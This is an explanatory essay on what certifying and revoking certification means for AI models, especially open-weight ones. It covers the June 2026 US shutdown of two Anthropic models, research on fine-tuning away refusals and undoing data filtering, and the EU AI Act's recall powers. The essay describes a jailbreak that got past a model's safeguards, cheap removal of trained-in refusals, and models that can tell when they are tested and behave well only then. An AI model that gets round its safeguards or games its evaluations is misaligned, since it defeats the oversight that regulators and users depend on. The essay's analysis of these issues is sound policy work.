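# What revoking certification can mean for AI models whose weights cannot be recalled

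## Certification, revocation and openly released weights

Certification is a formal finding by an authorised body that a product, person or organisation meets a stated standard. Lifts, aircraft and medicines all depend on it, and several proposals would extend it to artificial intelligence models. Certification schemes normally assume that whoever gives an approval can also take it back. This is harder in practice for some AI models, because their developers have published them for anyone to download and nobody can collect the copies afterwards.

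### What weights are and who can hold them

An AI model like those behind chatbots consists mostly of billions of numbers called weights, which the developer's computers adjust during training until the model gives useful responses. A 2024 report by NTIA, the US telecommunications and information agency, explained that the weights determine what output a model produces from a given input. Anyone who has the weights, the matching software and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help.

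The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes seven levels of access that developers can give to a model. At the first level, outsiders cannot use the model at all. At the second, people can use it only through an application, as with the image generator Midjourney. At the third, other companies' software can also send it requests through a programming interface (API). At the fourth, customers can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples, while the weights stay on the provider's machines. All of these are hosted models. Open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, form the fifth level and differ sharply from hosted ones, because users download the weights and run them on their own computers. The last two levels add the training data and code, with licence restrictions at the sixth and none at the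 seventh.

Most models the press calls "open source" are only open-weight, because their developers don't release the training data or training code. This difference hardly matters for revocation, because the weights are enough to run the model.

Developers and users have good reasons to want open weights. Bengio and colleagues point to researchers who could never afford to train a leading model, speakers of minority languages who can adapt one, and users who want to keep sensitive data on their own devices. Running a model where its developer cannot see it helps keep that data private, but it also makes revocation hard.

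### The parts of a certificate

The safety certificate for a lift in an office building, for example, has an issuer (the inspection body), an object (that particular lift) and a standard (the safety code that the inspector applied). It also has a scope (perhaps eight passengers and no freight) and a duration (perhaps a year). Its legal effect is that the owner may not run the lift without a valid certificate.

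A certificate for an AI model would need the same six parts. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a proposal for a global standard, treats approval as lasting only while the system meets its conditions. It would let an issuer suspend or revoke a certificate after a serious incident, or if the evidence turned out to be wrong or incomplete, the system changed beyond its approved scope, or regulators changed their thresholds. A model could lose its certificate on some of these grounds even if its weights had not changed.

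The proposal describes the result as a revocable "right to operate". Revoking that right does not remove the ability to operate. If an inspector cancels a lift's certificate, the motor still works. The lift stops because the owner has a legal duty to stop it and the inspector knows where it is.

### Revocation, suspension, withdrawal and recall

People use these four words loosely, which does little harm for most products. But for downloadable models, the differences in meaning determine what an authority can achieve.

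Revocation is the permanent withdrawal of a certificate or approval by the body that issued it. For example, a city can revoke a taxi driver's licence, but the driver still knows how to drive.

Suspension is the temporary form. The international vocabulary standard for certification, which NIST's *Suspension* entry reproduces, defines it as a "temporary restriction of the statement of conformity" by the issuer, covering all or part of the certificate's scope. A suspended certificate does not prove that anything is wrong with the product, because the standard's examples include an issuer that has temporarily stopped doing that kind of assessment.

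Withdrawal and recall concern the goods themselves. The UK's Food Standards Agency draws the line at the consumer. In a withdrawal, a business takes unsafe food out of the supply chain before shoppers have it: the yoghurt never leaves the warehouse. In a recall, shoppers already have the yoghurt in their fridges, and the business must ask them to return it or throw it away. For AI models, withdrawal means that a supplier stops further supply, and recall means retrieving, disabling or repairing the copies that users already have. (Certification bodies muddy the water here. The glossary of ONAC, an accreditation body, pairs "withdraw" with "revoke".)

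Revocation can happen without either of the physical steps, and a company can recall a product that never had a certificate.

### The shutdown of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government caused two commercial AI models to become unavailable worldwide within hours. The case is the clearest demonstration so far of what an authority can do to a hosted model, although it was unrelated to certification.

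The AI company Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. As Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 was released to the general public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The government learned of the researchers' report.

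At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Department. Such a letter imposes a licence requirement on a single company immediately, without prior public rulemaking. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), carrying a Bloomberg story, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had forbidden the company to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and had threatened criminal and civil penalties. The ban extended to foreign nationals inside the United States, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said it covered the company's own foreign employees.

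Americans lost access to both models, although the order did not bar them from using either. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) described the practical effect as a global kill switch. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reported that this appeared to be the first time Washington had forced a commercial AI product offline.

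Rozenshtein sets out two conflicting accounts of how dangerous the bypass was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, described a grave vulnerability and said that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. Anthropic called the technique narrow and the flaws minor, and said that other public models could find them too. The company had an obvious interest in describing them that way, but the government had done little formal review of its own evidence. S&P Global (2026) reported that the head of the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none.

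Access came back in stages. On 26 June a second letter dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved entities. The law firm Mayer Brown noted in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that this letter kept the requirement for Fable 5. Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to catch the behaviour in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and a less capable model answers the request instead. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the first letter.

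Press reports called this a recall, and Anthropic objected in its statement to "recalling a commercial model". Strictly speaking, the company withdrew the model, meaning that it stopped supplying a service. But withdrawing a hosted model does everything a recall would do, because users have no copies of it.

### Why the same order could not have reached downloaded copies

Suppose that Anthropic had instead published the weights on 9 June and then received the same letter, with the same penalties, at the same time. It could have done everything in its power to comply by taking down its download page and closing its own service, but copies downloaded over the previous three days would have kept working. The order might also have been harder to defend legally, because US export rules make an exception for widely disseminated software. The actual letter worked because Anthropic, the one company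 it addressed, controlled the servers. As Rozenshtein puts it, when a company serves a model over an API, "the weights never leave Anthropic's servers".

When Anthropic tested other models on the one vulnerability for which Fable 5 had written exploit code, all of them produced the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* reports that Moonshot released Kimi K2.7-Code under a permissive licence in the week of the shutdown, and that another Chinese developer, Z.ai, published the weights of GLM-5.2 days later. Transformer does not claim that these models matched Mythos. But if the downloadable Kimi behaves like the one Anthropic tested, the behaviour that prompted the order was available throughout those 19 days in a model whose weights no government could recall.

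Bengio and colleagues write that once a developer has released a model's weights, they "cannot be recalled". Their report draws on more than 100 experts and makes no policy recommendations, so it is fair to read this as a description of the technology rather than an argument against openness. They note that sites hosting weights for download can remove a model, which is a significant barrier for many casual wrongdoers. A motivated person can still get a copy if somebody has saved the file or posted it elsewhere. Some releases never depended on a hosting site. NTIA cites Mistral AI, which published its model Mixtral 8x7b through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party can control distribution.

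Theft would have much the same result. If an intruder copied a hosted model's weights and passed them on, shutting down the provider's service would not stop the stolen copies.

Fixing an open-weight model after release is hardly easier than recalling it. A company that hosts a model can roll out a fix to every user at once, but Bengio and colleagues point out that the developer of an open-weight model cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update. Some users would have a reason to refuse one. For example, Anthropic's new classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Fable 5's users got it whether or not they wanted it, but someone running a downloaded model could leave such a filter out. Businesses that build products on an open-weight model also inherit its flaws, and each must decide whether to install the fix.

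### The levers a developer gives up

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a developer can do while it hosts a model, and argue that a download ends each of these powers "with respect to that copy". The qualification matters, because a developer that publishes weights and also runs a hosted version keeps full control of the hosted version. The June case shows most of the levers in use:

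- Monitoring. Anthropic kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it could study attempts to get round the safeguards. A copy on someone else's computer sends nothing back, so the developer may never learn of the misuse that would justify revoking a certificate.
- Account bans and limits. A host can slow down or cut off one customer and leave the rest alone. It can also admit only a chosen few, as happened with Mythos 5 after 26 June. People who run their own copies have no account to close.
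- Updates. The classifier was one. Users of downloaded weights can refuse such changes, and they can also strip out safeguards that the model already had.
- Shutdown.

None of these controls is perfect, even for a hosted model. Users get past safeguards, as Amazon's researchers did, and a provider can miss abuse that looks like ordinary work. But a provider that finds a problem late can still act on it. Because that option is lost once weights are openly released, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends testing for worst-case misuse before release and building tools to trace harmful models already in circulation, since prevention will sometimes fail.

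### What a change of status makes anyone do

An issuer can always revoke a certificate by changing an entry in a register. The change is just as valid for a model on ten million laptops as for a model on one company's servers, but it is unclear what it would make anyone do.

One answer comes from *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes giving each AI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on someone's behalf) a digital credential as proof of its legal authority. Revoking the credential would not depend on the agent's cooperation, because the other party's software would reject the agent once it had received notice of the revocation. *AI Deployment Authorisation* relies on a similar effect in proposing public, tamper-evident logs that would show insurers, regulators and operators the same current status.

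Both designs work through relying parties, meaning anyone who checks a certificate before deciding whether to trust or use the thing certified. For a revocation to have an effect, relying parties must learn of it and have a reason to act on it, and the user must need something from them. An agent signing a contract meets this last condition because it needs a counterparty, but a model answering questions on a private computer does not.

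Revoking a model's certification could affect two users with identical copies very differently. A hospital whose insurer insists on a certified model might have to stop using it within days, but someone who downloaded it to write malware could keep using it, since they never checked the register of certified models.

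## What a certificate can say about a model that anyone can modify

Before the hospital's insurer can rely on a register of certified models, someone has to decide what each entry refers to. For an open-weight model, the issuer could certify any of three things. The first is one exact file. The second is the model together with its safeguards, such as its training to refuse dangerous requests. The third is everything that other people might make from the model, which the issuer could try to cover because anyone who downloads the file can train it further.

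These are different promises, and different evidence would break each one.

| What the issuer certifies | What it would claim | What would prove the claim false |
|---|---|---|
| The exact file | This file, run with these settings, scored below a danger threshold on these tests | Someone reruns the tests on the same file and gets a different result, or finds a fault in the tests |
| The model with its safeguards | The model refuses dangerous requests, and removing the refusals takes at least a stated effort | Someone removes them with less effort |
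| Everything others could make from it | Nobody with a stated budget and skill could turn the model into one that crosses the threshold | One modified version that crosses it within that budget |

The claims further down the table would tell a regulator more, but they are also easier to refute.

### The exact file

Certifying a file makes sense, and open weights make the certificate easier to check. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) used only downloadable models, because their weights are fixed and any researcher can later test the identical version. A company that hosts a model can change it without telling anyone, leaving nobody able to repeat the earlier test. An issuer could identify the certified file by its cryptographic hash, a short string that is computed from the file and changes if even one weight changes.

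Such a certificate covers only the file that the inspectors tested. If the hospital fine-tunes the model on its own discharge letters, it is no longer running that file. Toh and Jain point out that people can turn a model that passed its evaluation into any number of versions that would have failed, and that no mechanism exists for testing those versions before they are used.

### The model with its safeguards

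People who run their own copy of a model can leave out a separate filter, but developers also train safeguards into the weights, and these take more work to remove.

Users can remove a model's refusals because of how the model learned them. A model picks up most of its knowledge early, from a huge amount of text. Refusal training comes later and mostly changes how the model responds, leaving its knowledge in place. All training adjusts the weights in response to examples, and it works the same way whether it rewards refusing or complying. Anyone who has the weights can therefore use the developer's method to train the model to comply.

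*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) found that estimates of how long these safeguards last depend on who does the testing. People who design a defence often report that it survives thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. When other researchers attack, even the best defences hold for only around several hundred steps, where each step is one update of the weights. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the figure lower still, at dozens of examples and a matter of minutes. An issuer should therefore not accept a developer's own figure.

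A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models differed in what the team had removed from the training text. For the strictest version, the team removed every document that a keyword list had flagged as possibly relevant to biological weapons, about 8% of the main training text. The filtered models scored around chance on questions about the subject when they could not compare multiple-choice options, and their general abilities did not suffer.

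The team next attacked its own models by fine-tuning them on biology papers. The filtered models substantially resisted the attack for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as safeguards added after training could withstand. When the team instead fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopedia text, a leading safeguard added after training quickly stopped working, but the filtered models gained none of the knowledge that filtering had kept out. This matters for the hospital, which could accidentally remove a certified model's safeguards.

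O'Brien and colleagues are frank about the limits:

- A filtered model doesn't know the dangerous facts, but it can still read. Given a passage containing the answer, it answered well. A second safeguard blocked this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.
- The models were small, had no training as chatbots, and faced only question-and-answer tests on harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge.
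- Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge and not for general tendencies, such as producing toxic text.
- Any attack the team tried gives only a lower bound on what a better attacker could do.

They also concede that 10,000 steps is not very much. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the filter would cost under $100 in computing if the attacker already had suitable data. Such data can be expensive. The makers of the dataset that O'Brien and colleagues used spent over $200,000 on it and its accompanying tests, and truly hazardous data might be harder to assemble. Maiwald and colleagues also tested specialised biology models trained without viral proteins. Further training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for about $80, even in the largest model.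 The cost rose with model size, which is encouraging, but it was almost nothing for the smallest models.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, ask what it would take to turn results like these into a certificate. They define recovery time, τ, as the number of updates an attacker needs before the model's error on the forbidden task falls below a set level. A certificate is a guaranteed minimum, B, which the issuer works out from some property of the released weights, such that

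B ≤ τ(A) for every attack A in a stated family.

An "attack-relative" certificate covers a single attack. A "robust" certificate covers a larger family of attacks, so it has to hold even against the fastest one.

Their main result is that measuring how much information about the forbidden subject remains in a model cannot supply B on its own. Two sets of weights can give identical outputs for every input but respond quite differently to further training. In one mathematical example, a model retains no information about the forbidden task, yet an attacker recovers the ability in a single update.

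They then retested the *Deep Ignorance* models. They rewrote the filtered model's weights without changing its outputs, and it then learned the attack's training material about as well as the unfiltered model. They conclude that the original resistance was an artefact of how the weights were expressed. Their experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. Their attack ran for fewer than 300 updates, against 10,000 in the original, and on fresh questions the rewritten model still trailed the unfiltered one, although by less than half the earlier gap. Even so, the retest is a problem for an issuer, because the B on a certificate could depend on an attack that nobody had thought of when the issuer signed it.

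Better methods may come. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical knowledge and also actively suppressed it during a model's initial training. For a model with one billion weights, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as with filtering alone. This result may not hold for much larger models or against attacks like the one Rosati and colleagues used. For now, an issuer could honestly certify that removing a good safeguard takes some tens of dollars of computing and a suitable dataset, but few people would consider that a certificate of safety.

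### Everything that others could make from it

The third kind of certificate states how dangerous the model could become if malicious people modified it, regardless of its safeguards. A study that OpenAI carried out before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025 probably comes closest to providing the necessary evidence.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, modified gpt-oss as an attacker might. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to web search, and in cybersecurity, using hacking puzzles. They did not release the resulting models.

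The first step easily reduced refusals to nearly zero while preserving the model's general abilities, so a certificate for gpt-oss with its safeguards would have failed at that point.

The second step had limited results. In biology, the modified model beat o3, an OpenAI model available only through the company, by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse than o3 on the others. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3. In cybersecurity, the extra training barely helped, and the model could not complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon.

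OpenAI had already placed o3 below "High", its label for models that could, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High either, even after this treatment.

Wallace and colleagues list several ways they may have underestimated the model, which limits how far an issuer could rely on their findings. Their training datasets were fairly small and their tools simple, and an attacker might gain something by teaching the model the biology that OpenAI had left out. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets by about half, though this seems to have made little difference to what the model knew. They also tested a near-final version of the model, which is reasonable for research but not enough for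 a certificate tied to an exact file.

METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the study's methods under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. Two of its remaining points matter for certification. First, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for High in biology and chemistry before testing, but it did not share them, so outsiders cannot refute a claim that a model falls below them. Second, the study left out better-resourced actors. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own purposes and then publishes it. An attacker could start from that version and benefit from work far beyond their own budget.

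A "worst case" always depends on the assumed attacker. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that developers describe this attacker before they test, under six headings: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A certificate would need a similar description to be falsifiable. If the issuer had assumed a lone novice with a month to work, a successful attack by a state laboratory would not prove the certificate wrong.

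Hardly any developers publish such evidence. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025 and found that only gpt-oss's reported tests under tampering. Other developers may have run such tests without reporting them. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) examined 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one satisfied all four of the evaluation approaches they propose for open-weight models, and most satisfied none. An issuer starting now would have to produce nearly all the evidence itself.

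### Three grounds for revocation

Suppose the issuer has managed all this and signed a certificate. It might later want to revoke it for three quite different reasons.

The original test may have been wrong. METR had asked for extra checks on one of OpenAI's biology tests, and an early version overestimated what models could do. OpenAI corrected it and reran every model. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on a standard set of four-option questions about hazardous biology, where guessing should score 25%. Both faults make models look more dangerous than they are. It is more worrying when a test makes a model look safer than it is. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models are better at telling when they are being tested, and a model that behaves well only during tests could be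 certified when it shouldn't be.

New techniques may draw out more capability from the same file. Casper and colleagues use the term "capability overhangs" for abilities that standard tests miss but that a little fine-tuning or longer reasoning brings out. Safeguards have a similar problem. The files of the *Deep Ignorance* models did not change between 2025 and 2026, but the case for the models' resistance weakened because Rosati and colleagues devised a new attack.

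The world may also have changed while the file stayed the same. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) estimates risk from the model's capability together with who might misuse it, where people deploy it and how well society can cope. Of these, only capability is in the file. An October 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page found that a downloadable model could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. The danger depends partly on how long users wait, so the same model would be much less of a threat if updates arrived within minutes.

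An issuer can prepare fully for the first ground. It can publish the tests along with the file's hash, invite anyone to rerun them, and say in advance how large a discrepancy would lead it to revoke the certificate. Open weights help here because outsiders can run the tests on the certified file themselves.

An issuer can prepare only partly for new techniques. The *Framework* argues that open-weight models need a different margin of safety because most controls on how people use a model disappear once the weights are released. A sensible issuer would therefore refuse to certify a model that came close to the threshold, and would put an expiry date on any certificate it granted. But nobody knows how wide the margin should be, because the issuer can't measure today how much next year's techniques will improve the model.

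Changes in the world are the hardest to foresee, but an issuer can write down its assumptions. For example, a certificate might state that it depends on software makers delivering urgent fixes within two weeks. If they stop doing so, the issuer has a reason to revoke the certificate that it published in advance. The issuer will still be unprepared for changes that nobody thought to list.

An exact-file certificate would avoid most of these problems. New attacks and changes in the world cannot alter what a particular file scored on a particular day, so the issuer would rarely have to revoke the certificate. But this durability is a poor reason to prefer it, because it lasts only by not covering the things most likely to go wrong.

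### Whether only worst-case certificates are worth issuing

Some would conclude that only the third certificate is worth having. A person who wants to misuse a model will pick the most dangerous version they can find or make, so a regulator can learn little about what that person could do from how the original behaves. AISI calls testing under hostile fine-tuning "a crucial step for open-weight releases".

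One objection to a worst-case test is that few useful open models would pass it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open models perform about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. Epoch AI, a research institute, puts the average lag in general capability since January 2026 at four months. In July 2025, OpenAI was treating one of its hosted products as High capability in biology and chemistry. If open models trail by months, some have probably reached a similar level by now, although neither comparison measures biology specifically. OpenAI could protect its hosted product with safeguards, but a worst-case test doesn't count safeguards that an attacker can remove from an open model.

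Refusing to certify the strongest open models would have drawbacks. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) argues that open weights encourage competition and give Americans more control over the technology they rely on. Testing is also expensive, and a university laboratory could not pay for a simulated attack on the scale of OpenAI's. Artzi, an academic who uses open models in research, writes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that it is easy to imagine certification working better with a stable group of large companies.

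The cost problem looks manageable. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) proposes that researchers record how much each evaluation reveals and how much burden it imposes, so that regulators can choose the lighter of two equally effective tests. A small model that falls far below the threshold on cheap tests hardly needs to be tested with a million-dollar attack. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) would go further and let the degree of openness depend on demonstrated safety, instead of setting a single pass mark for every release.

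The remaining part of the reply, that capable models would fail the test, doesn't show that the test is wrong. If a model can give a novice serious help with a biological weapon after someone spends a few hundred dollars modifying it, its usefulness to everyone else is a reason to weigh the benefits openly against the danger, but not a reason to certify the model as safe. OpenAI's results for gpt-oss also suggest that the bar doesn't exclude every model.

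A worst-case certificate would still prove less than the word "certified" implies, because it would show only that a capable team tried to make the model dangerous and failed. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can show that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". The same month, Anthropic warned that it might soon be unable to rule out the next level of dangerous capability in its own models.

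The other two kinds of certificate are still useful alongside worst-case certificates. The hospital wants to know whether the file it downloaded summarises patient notes accurately, and an exact-file certificate can show that well. A regulator worried about bioterrorism needs the worst-case certificate. The same model could properly hold the first and fail the second, so a register that listed it only as "certified" would mislead either the hospital or the regulator.

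## What laws and bills attach to approval, and what revoking it changes

An entry in a register of certified models has consequences only if a law, an insurer or a buyer attaches them. Legislators in Europe and the United States have attached, or considered attaching, four kinds of benefit to approval, and revocation takes away something different in each case.

| Legal effect | What approval gives | What revocation takes away |
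|---|---|---|
| Permission to market | The right to sell or publish the model | The right to supply any more of it |
| Liability shield | A defence if someone sues over an injury | The defence, for later injuries |
| Eligibility for purchase | Access to buyers who accept only approved models | New contracts and renewals |
| Public label | A mark or register entry that strangers can rely on | The right to display the mark |

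A developer that loses permission to market an open-weight model must close its download page, but existing copies keep working. Losing the other three benefits changes what the developer might pay in court, whom it can sell to and what it may print on its website, but doesn't affect those copies either. If legislators want users to stop running a model, the law needs to impose a separate duty on users.

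### The European Union's power to recall a model

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in 2024, distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can do many kinds of tasks and serves as a component. A system is the product someone builds around a model, such as a program that drafts a hospital's discharge letters. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most systems.

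The European Commission's strongest power over models is in Article 93 of the EU AI Act. The Commission may request that a provider meet its ordinary duties under the Act, reduce a serious risk that an official evaluation has found, or restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The only stated condition for a recall is that it be "necessary and appropriate". The AI Office can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the model is a highly capable one that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, the provider can offer commitments during that dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding and close the case.

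A provider that ignores a Commission request risks a fine under Article 101. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the maximum as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a company for giving misleading answers or refusing to let officials test a model. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

Less than six weeks later, on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". A journalist had asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, some of which had used a wiki in Graz as a message board. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously raised recall in connection with particular incidents.

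The threat is credible against OpenAI's hosted models because OpenAI runs them on its own servers and could switch one off for European users, much as Anthropic switched off two models in June.

### What a recall could require of an open-weight provider

The Act does not define the recall of a model. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines only the recall and withdrawal "of an AI system", and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows that the amendments of July 2026 did not change either definition. A recall is any measure meant to get a system back from deployers, take it out of service or disable it, and a withdrawal is any measure meant to stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market.

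If a court borrowed the first definition for a model with public weights, getting the model back would achieve nothing, because a user who returns a file still has the original. Disabling the model would require a remote switch, which ordinary weight files don't have. Only the people running the model could take it out of service, so the provider could do little more than ask them to do so.

However, the definition covers any measure "aiming to achieve" these results, so a measure can count even if it fails. On this reading, a provider would have carried out a recall if it had done four things:

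- closed its download page
- shut down its own hosted version
- published a warning
- written to every business that it knew was using the model.

It would have complied even if nobody deleted a single copy.

Article 93 seems more naturally read as a duty to make a serious effort at recall than as a duty to achieve it. The Commission could argue that a provider that chose to publish the weights should not escape a fine because recall is now impossible. That argument has some moral force, but it would turn Article 93 into a penalty for releasing a model openly, which the Act allows.

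Even that duty would miss some users, because the definition of "deployer" it borrows from Article 3 excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The duty would cover a hospital's copy but not a hobbyist's.

A recent amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), suggests that EU legislators expect less of providers that have given up control. It bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of people without their consent, if the provider intended this or failed to take reasonable precautions against it. Where users get round the safeguards, Recital 12 calls for corrective measures that are reasonable given how the provider released the system, and gives open-source releases as an example. It suggests tracking misuse for providers that keep "effective control", for instance through a web interface. A recital only explains a law, and this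 one concerns a single ban, so the Commission would not have to read Article 93 the same way.

Withdrawal is easier to apply because the provider can stop supplying the weights and a regulator can check whether it has. Under Article 2, reproduced in ETO AGORA, a collection of AI laws, the Act also covers companies outside Europe that place models on the EU market. A Chinese developer that did so would have the same duty as a French one, although the Commission might struggle to collect a fine from a company with no European business.

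Copies held by others are a bigger gap. Article 3 defines a "distributor" as someone who makes an AI system available, and a site that only stores another company's weights does not clearly fit that definition. A withdrawal request to the provider would not bind that site.

### Open-source relief and people who modify models

The AI Act is more lenient towards open-source developers in some respects. The reasoning, Teichmann (2026) explains in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, is that developers who release their weights no longer control how people use them, so more of the burden should move to those who deploy the model. He also reports legal scholar Philipp Hacker's complaint that the Act is unclear about how open a model must be to qualify.

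This relief for open-source models mostly removes paperwork, and it isn't available for models with systemic risk, a category that normally begins at 10^25 computing operations in training. Article 93 contains no open-source exception, so the Commission could still request a recall from a small open-weight developer that owes it very little documentation.

One provision could accidentally make recalls easier. Anyone who builds a high-risk system must sign a written agreement with its component suppliers on the information and technical help the builder needs. As amended in 2026, the rule exempts free and open-source components unless they are general-purpose models. If builders follow it, the developer of an open-weight model will have a list of at least some businesses that depend on the model, and could send them a recall notice. The amendment doesn't explain how a developer can sign agreements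 with people who downloaded its model without its knowledge.

Under the Act, someone who fine-tunes a model may become the provider of a new one, with duties limited to what they changed. Teichmann calls the threshold for this one of the Act's most significant grey areas. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines offered a rule of thumb that a modifier becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

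That threshold makes sense for a company that substantially rebuilds a model, but it is far too high to cover someone who removes its safeguards, which AISI found can take minutes. A person who removes a model's refusals and republishes it would therefore not normally count as a provider, and the Commission could not send that person an Article 93 request. It could write to the original developer, but that developer did not make the dangerous version and cannot take it down.

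The rules for systems are clearer. If a software company turns a general chatbot into a high-risk system, such as a tool for ranking job applicants, it becomes the provider of the new system. The original provider must still cooperate, including by disclosing known limitations, unless it clearly ruled out changing its system into a high-risk one, which a cautious developer will presumably do in its documentation.

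### Certificates for high-risk systems

The AI Act has a procedure for revoking certificates, but it applies to high-risk systems, not general-purpose models. Notified bodies issue the certificates. These are organisations that a national authority has approved to assess products. Under the European Commission's *Article 44*, a certificate lasts up to five years for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, and up to four years for a separate list of sensitive uses. The provider can extend it after a fresh assessment.

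If a notified body finds that a certified system no longer meets the requirements, it sets a deadline for the provider to fix the problem. If the provider fails, the notified body must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate ("withdraw" is the Act's word for "revoke"). The notified body must give reasons, and the provider can appeal.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 45 Information Obligations of Notified Bodies* shows that a certifier must report each suspension or withdrawal to the authority that supervises it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, if a certifier loses its own approval, the Act requires the authority to examine the effect on the certificates the certifier issued, report within three months, and make the certifier suspend or withdraw any it should not have granted.

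Teichmann writes that a deployer must suspend its use of a high-risk system that turns out to be non-compliant or to pose a risk. None of the four benefits comes with a separate duty like this. The duty works whether the weights are on the hospital's computers or somebody else's, but it depends on the hospital being a law-abiding organisation that can be located.

Still, each certificate covers one system. If a notified body revokes the certificate for the discharge-letter program, a second company's program can keep its own, even if it runs on the same weights. Recalling the model wouldn't automatically end either certificate, because the notified body would first have to find that the system no longer met the requirements.

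Supervision is split similarly. With some exceptions, the European Union's 2026 amendments give the AI Office authority over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and the Office can withdraw or recall those systems. When someone else builds a system on the model, a national authority is normally in charge. A dangerous flaw in a popular open-weight model could therefore require action from the AI Office and authorities in many of the EU's 27 countries.

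Little of this will happen soon. Cornelißen reports that the EU has postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems to 2027 and 2028. Some manufacturers will also be able to assess their own products against official standards, in which case there will be no outside certificate to revoke.

### How California dropped decertification

An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have had private bodies certify and decertify AI models, but the version the governor signed does not include those provisions.

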